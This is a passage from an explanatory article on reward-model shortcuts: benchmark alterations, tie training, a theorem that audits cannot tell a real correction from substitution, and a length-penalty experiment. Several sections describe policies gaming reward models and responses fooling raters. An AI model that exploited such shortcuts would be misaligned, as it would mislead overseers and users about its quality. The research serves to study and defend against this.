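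Accuracy fell substantially across ten leading reward models and judges, in many cases to below 50%. Of the seven models that output scores, the one that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain a shortcut. The right solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

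Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual error in predicting a human rating *s*:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where y′ is a paraphrase of *y* and α is 10. The second term works like a tie between the two versions.

| Category | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: altered | Paraphrase-trained: original | Paraphrase-trained: altered |
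|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat-Hard, the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the drop shrank too, but the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. A model that scored responses at random would show no drop, so accuracy on the altered pairs is more informative than the size of the drop.

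The new model also improved on alterations that were absent from training. The benefit extended to choosing the best of 64 responses, and a judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so part of its preference could reflect a shared style.

A model with a length bias can easily pass this test. Most of the alterations affect both responses in the same way, so the longer one usually stays longer, and a model that always picks it usually makes the same choice as before.

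### What changes when a policy chooses the responses

All the tests so far use a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution. But a policy trained against the reward model writes its own responses, and training keeps shifting them towards whatever scores well. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance well in best-of-N selection but less reliably in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages.

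Lamparth and colleagues classify what can happen when a developer makes a reward rely less on one surface feature. They compare a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward, looking at how the average true reward and the other surface features change.

| True reward | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
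| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a separate label, audit sensitivity, for cases where the outcome depends on which responses the developer used to work out the correction.

According to the central theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response.

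The proof constructs four cases with the same audit scores. Suppose responses vary in length, confidence and quality, and these features are independent in the audit responses. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is the sum of all three. The developer subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality. The audit scores match because every audit response has the same features, true reward and learned reward, both before and after the subtraction, in all four cases.

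The cases differ only in how the features are correlated in the policy's own responses. An optimised policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the reference copy. If the features are normally distributed with unit variance and β = 1, removing length from the reward lowers the average of any other feature by that feature's correlation with length.

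| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the third row, so the policy has not swapped length for confidence in the ordinary sense. But the definition counts any change in another surface feature as substitution, even a welcome one. If the correlation were −0.5 rather than 0.5, confidence would rise and the theorem would still hold.

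The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The theorem also depends on the audit responses differing from what the policy would write. If the audit responses come from the reference copy and β is known, the developer can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when that policy favours responses that the reference copy rarely writes.

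Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, which lets the policy move further from the reference copy. A correction can change the scale by accident, so Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to report the spread of scores before and after.

### The length-penalty experiment

To look for substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds for each value.

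| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

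Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful substitution, because penalising length discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The role of confidence is less clear than the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the growth in overconfidence could come from worse answers. A shorter response also leaves less room to work out an answer, which could lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. Penalising confidence as well as length and checking whether accuracy recovered would help separate the two explanations.

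A second experiment tested two published corrections on five reward models. One fits a curve to score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across all AlpacaEval responses, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the original. This can happen because the pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences within them, while best-of-N selection depends only on differences within a prompt. In one case, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

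They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, including two from their own retests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. So none had shown a clean success by this standard, although some may have achieved one.

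### Does this apply to changes in the data?

The length-penalty experiment altered the reward, not the preference pairs. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward and leaves the rest unchanged. Training on new data changes all the model's weights together, so the core feature can start to explain some of what the surface feature used to explain, as happened with tie training.

The model can also start relying on another surface feature. Suppose annotators value quality and length but not confidence. In the ordinary pairs, differences in length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5, and neither is correlated with quality. The table uses the same linear model as before, with one tie added for each ordinary pair.

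| Training data | Quality weight | Length weight | Confidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0 |
| With ties that differ only in length | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| With ties that differ in length and confidence independently | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The ordinary pairs still favour long responses. As the ties reduce the model's reliance on length, it uses confidence to fit part of that pattern. With an unlimited number of length-only ties, the length weight would fall to zero and the confidence weight would rise to 0.020. A test that measured only length would show complete success and miss the increase in the confidence weight.

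Lamparth and colleagues show that their classes also apply to changes in the data, because the classes depend only on the policies before and after the change. They expect audits to have the same blind spot for data changes, but their proof covers only corrections applied directly to a reward.

Some of the evidence does concern data. They consider overcorrection consistent with the poor policies that followed length balancing in work by Singhal, Bu and their colleagues, but they cannot rule out substitution because nobody measured other features. They also cite evidence that some leading reward models now prefer short responses, which makes these models less likely to rank a correct but wordy mathematics solution above a short wrong one. They attribute this preference to the developers' efforts to balance length in the training data.

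Those developers include the makers of the Skywork V2 models, one of which supplied the reward in the length-penalty experiment. The penalty may therefore have corrected for a bias that the reward model no longer had.

### Testing with optimised policies

The remedy is to measure the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the average true reward and the average surface features of the two optimised policies are enough to identify the outcome. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to collect.

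To test a data design, the developer can train one reward model on the original data and one on the redesigned data, then use each to select the best of N responses to the same prompts or to guide a short run of reinforcement learning. The developer compares at least the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses, and repeats the comparison with a policy from another model family. Best-of-N needs less compute than reinforcement learning, and increasing N shows whether a problem grows as selection becomes stricter.

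If quality falls, the developer can vary the strength of the correction to help find the reason. If a weaker correction improves quality, the full one went too far. If no strength helps, the feature was probably carrying useful information. When the correction is made through the design of the data, the developer can instead vary the share of ties or edited pairs.

Small samples limit these comparisons. With 1,000 prompts and accuracy near 50%, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a loss of 3 points could be noise. Checking many features also makes false alarms more likely. Even if nothing has changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

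The comparison also needs a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's faults. Tasks with answers that a program can check work best, because a judge trained on similar preferences may reward the same shortcut. Even a good result rules out a replacement shortcut only among the features that the developer measured.

### Choosing what looks good to the rater

A designer can separate length from quality because someone can recognise a short response that is better than a long one. But the rule "choose what looks good to the rater" fits the edited pairs, the reversed questions and the ties as well as it fits the original data, because the rater's verdict is the label. If a response fools the rater, the label is wrong and the rule still predicts that label.

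The reader who suggested a correlation of 0.8 between quick impressions and real quality also imagined a slower review with a correlation of 0.95. A developer could collect responses that score equally under the slow review but differently on quick impressions, and train on them as ties. Moya and colleagues agreed that this would reduce reliance on quick impressions but could not make the model more accurate than the slow review.

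The reader expected the two kinds of review to share most of their mistakes. Ties chosen by the slow review would not correct those shared mistakes. Moya and colleagues have not yet tested tie training on this kind of problem.

Detecting the rule requires information the rater didn't have, such as hidden tests for a program or an outcome that became known later. More variety in the training data is unlikely to help, because swaps, edits, reversals and ties only defeat rules that don't always match the label, and this rule always matches labels supplied by the rater. To make it fail, a developer needs some labels from a source that can overrule the rater, and such sources exist only for some tasks.
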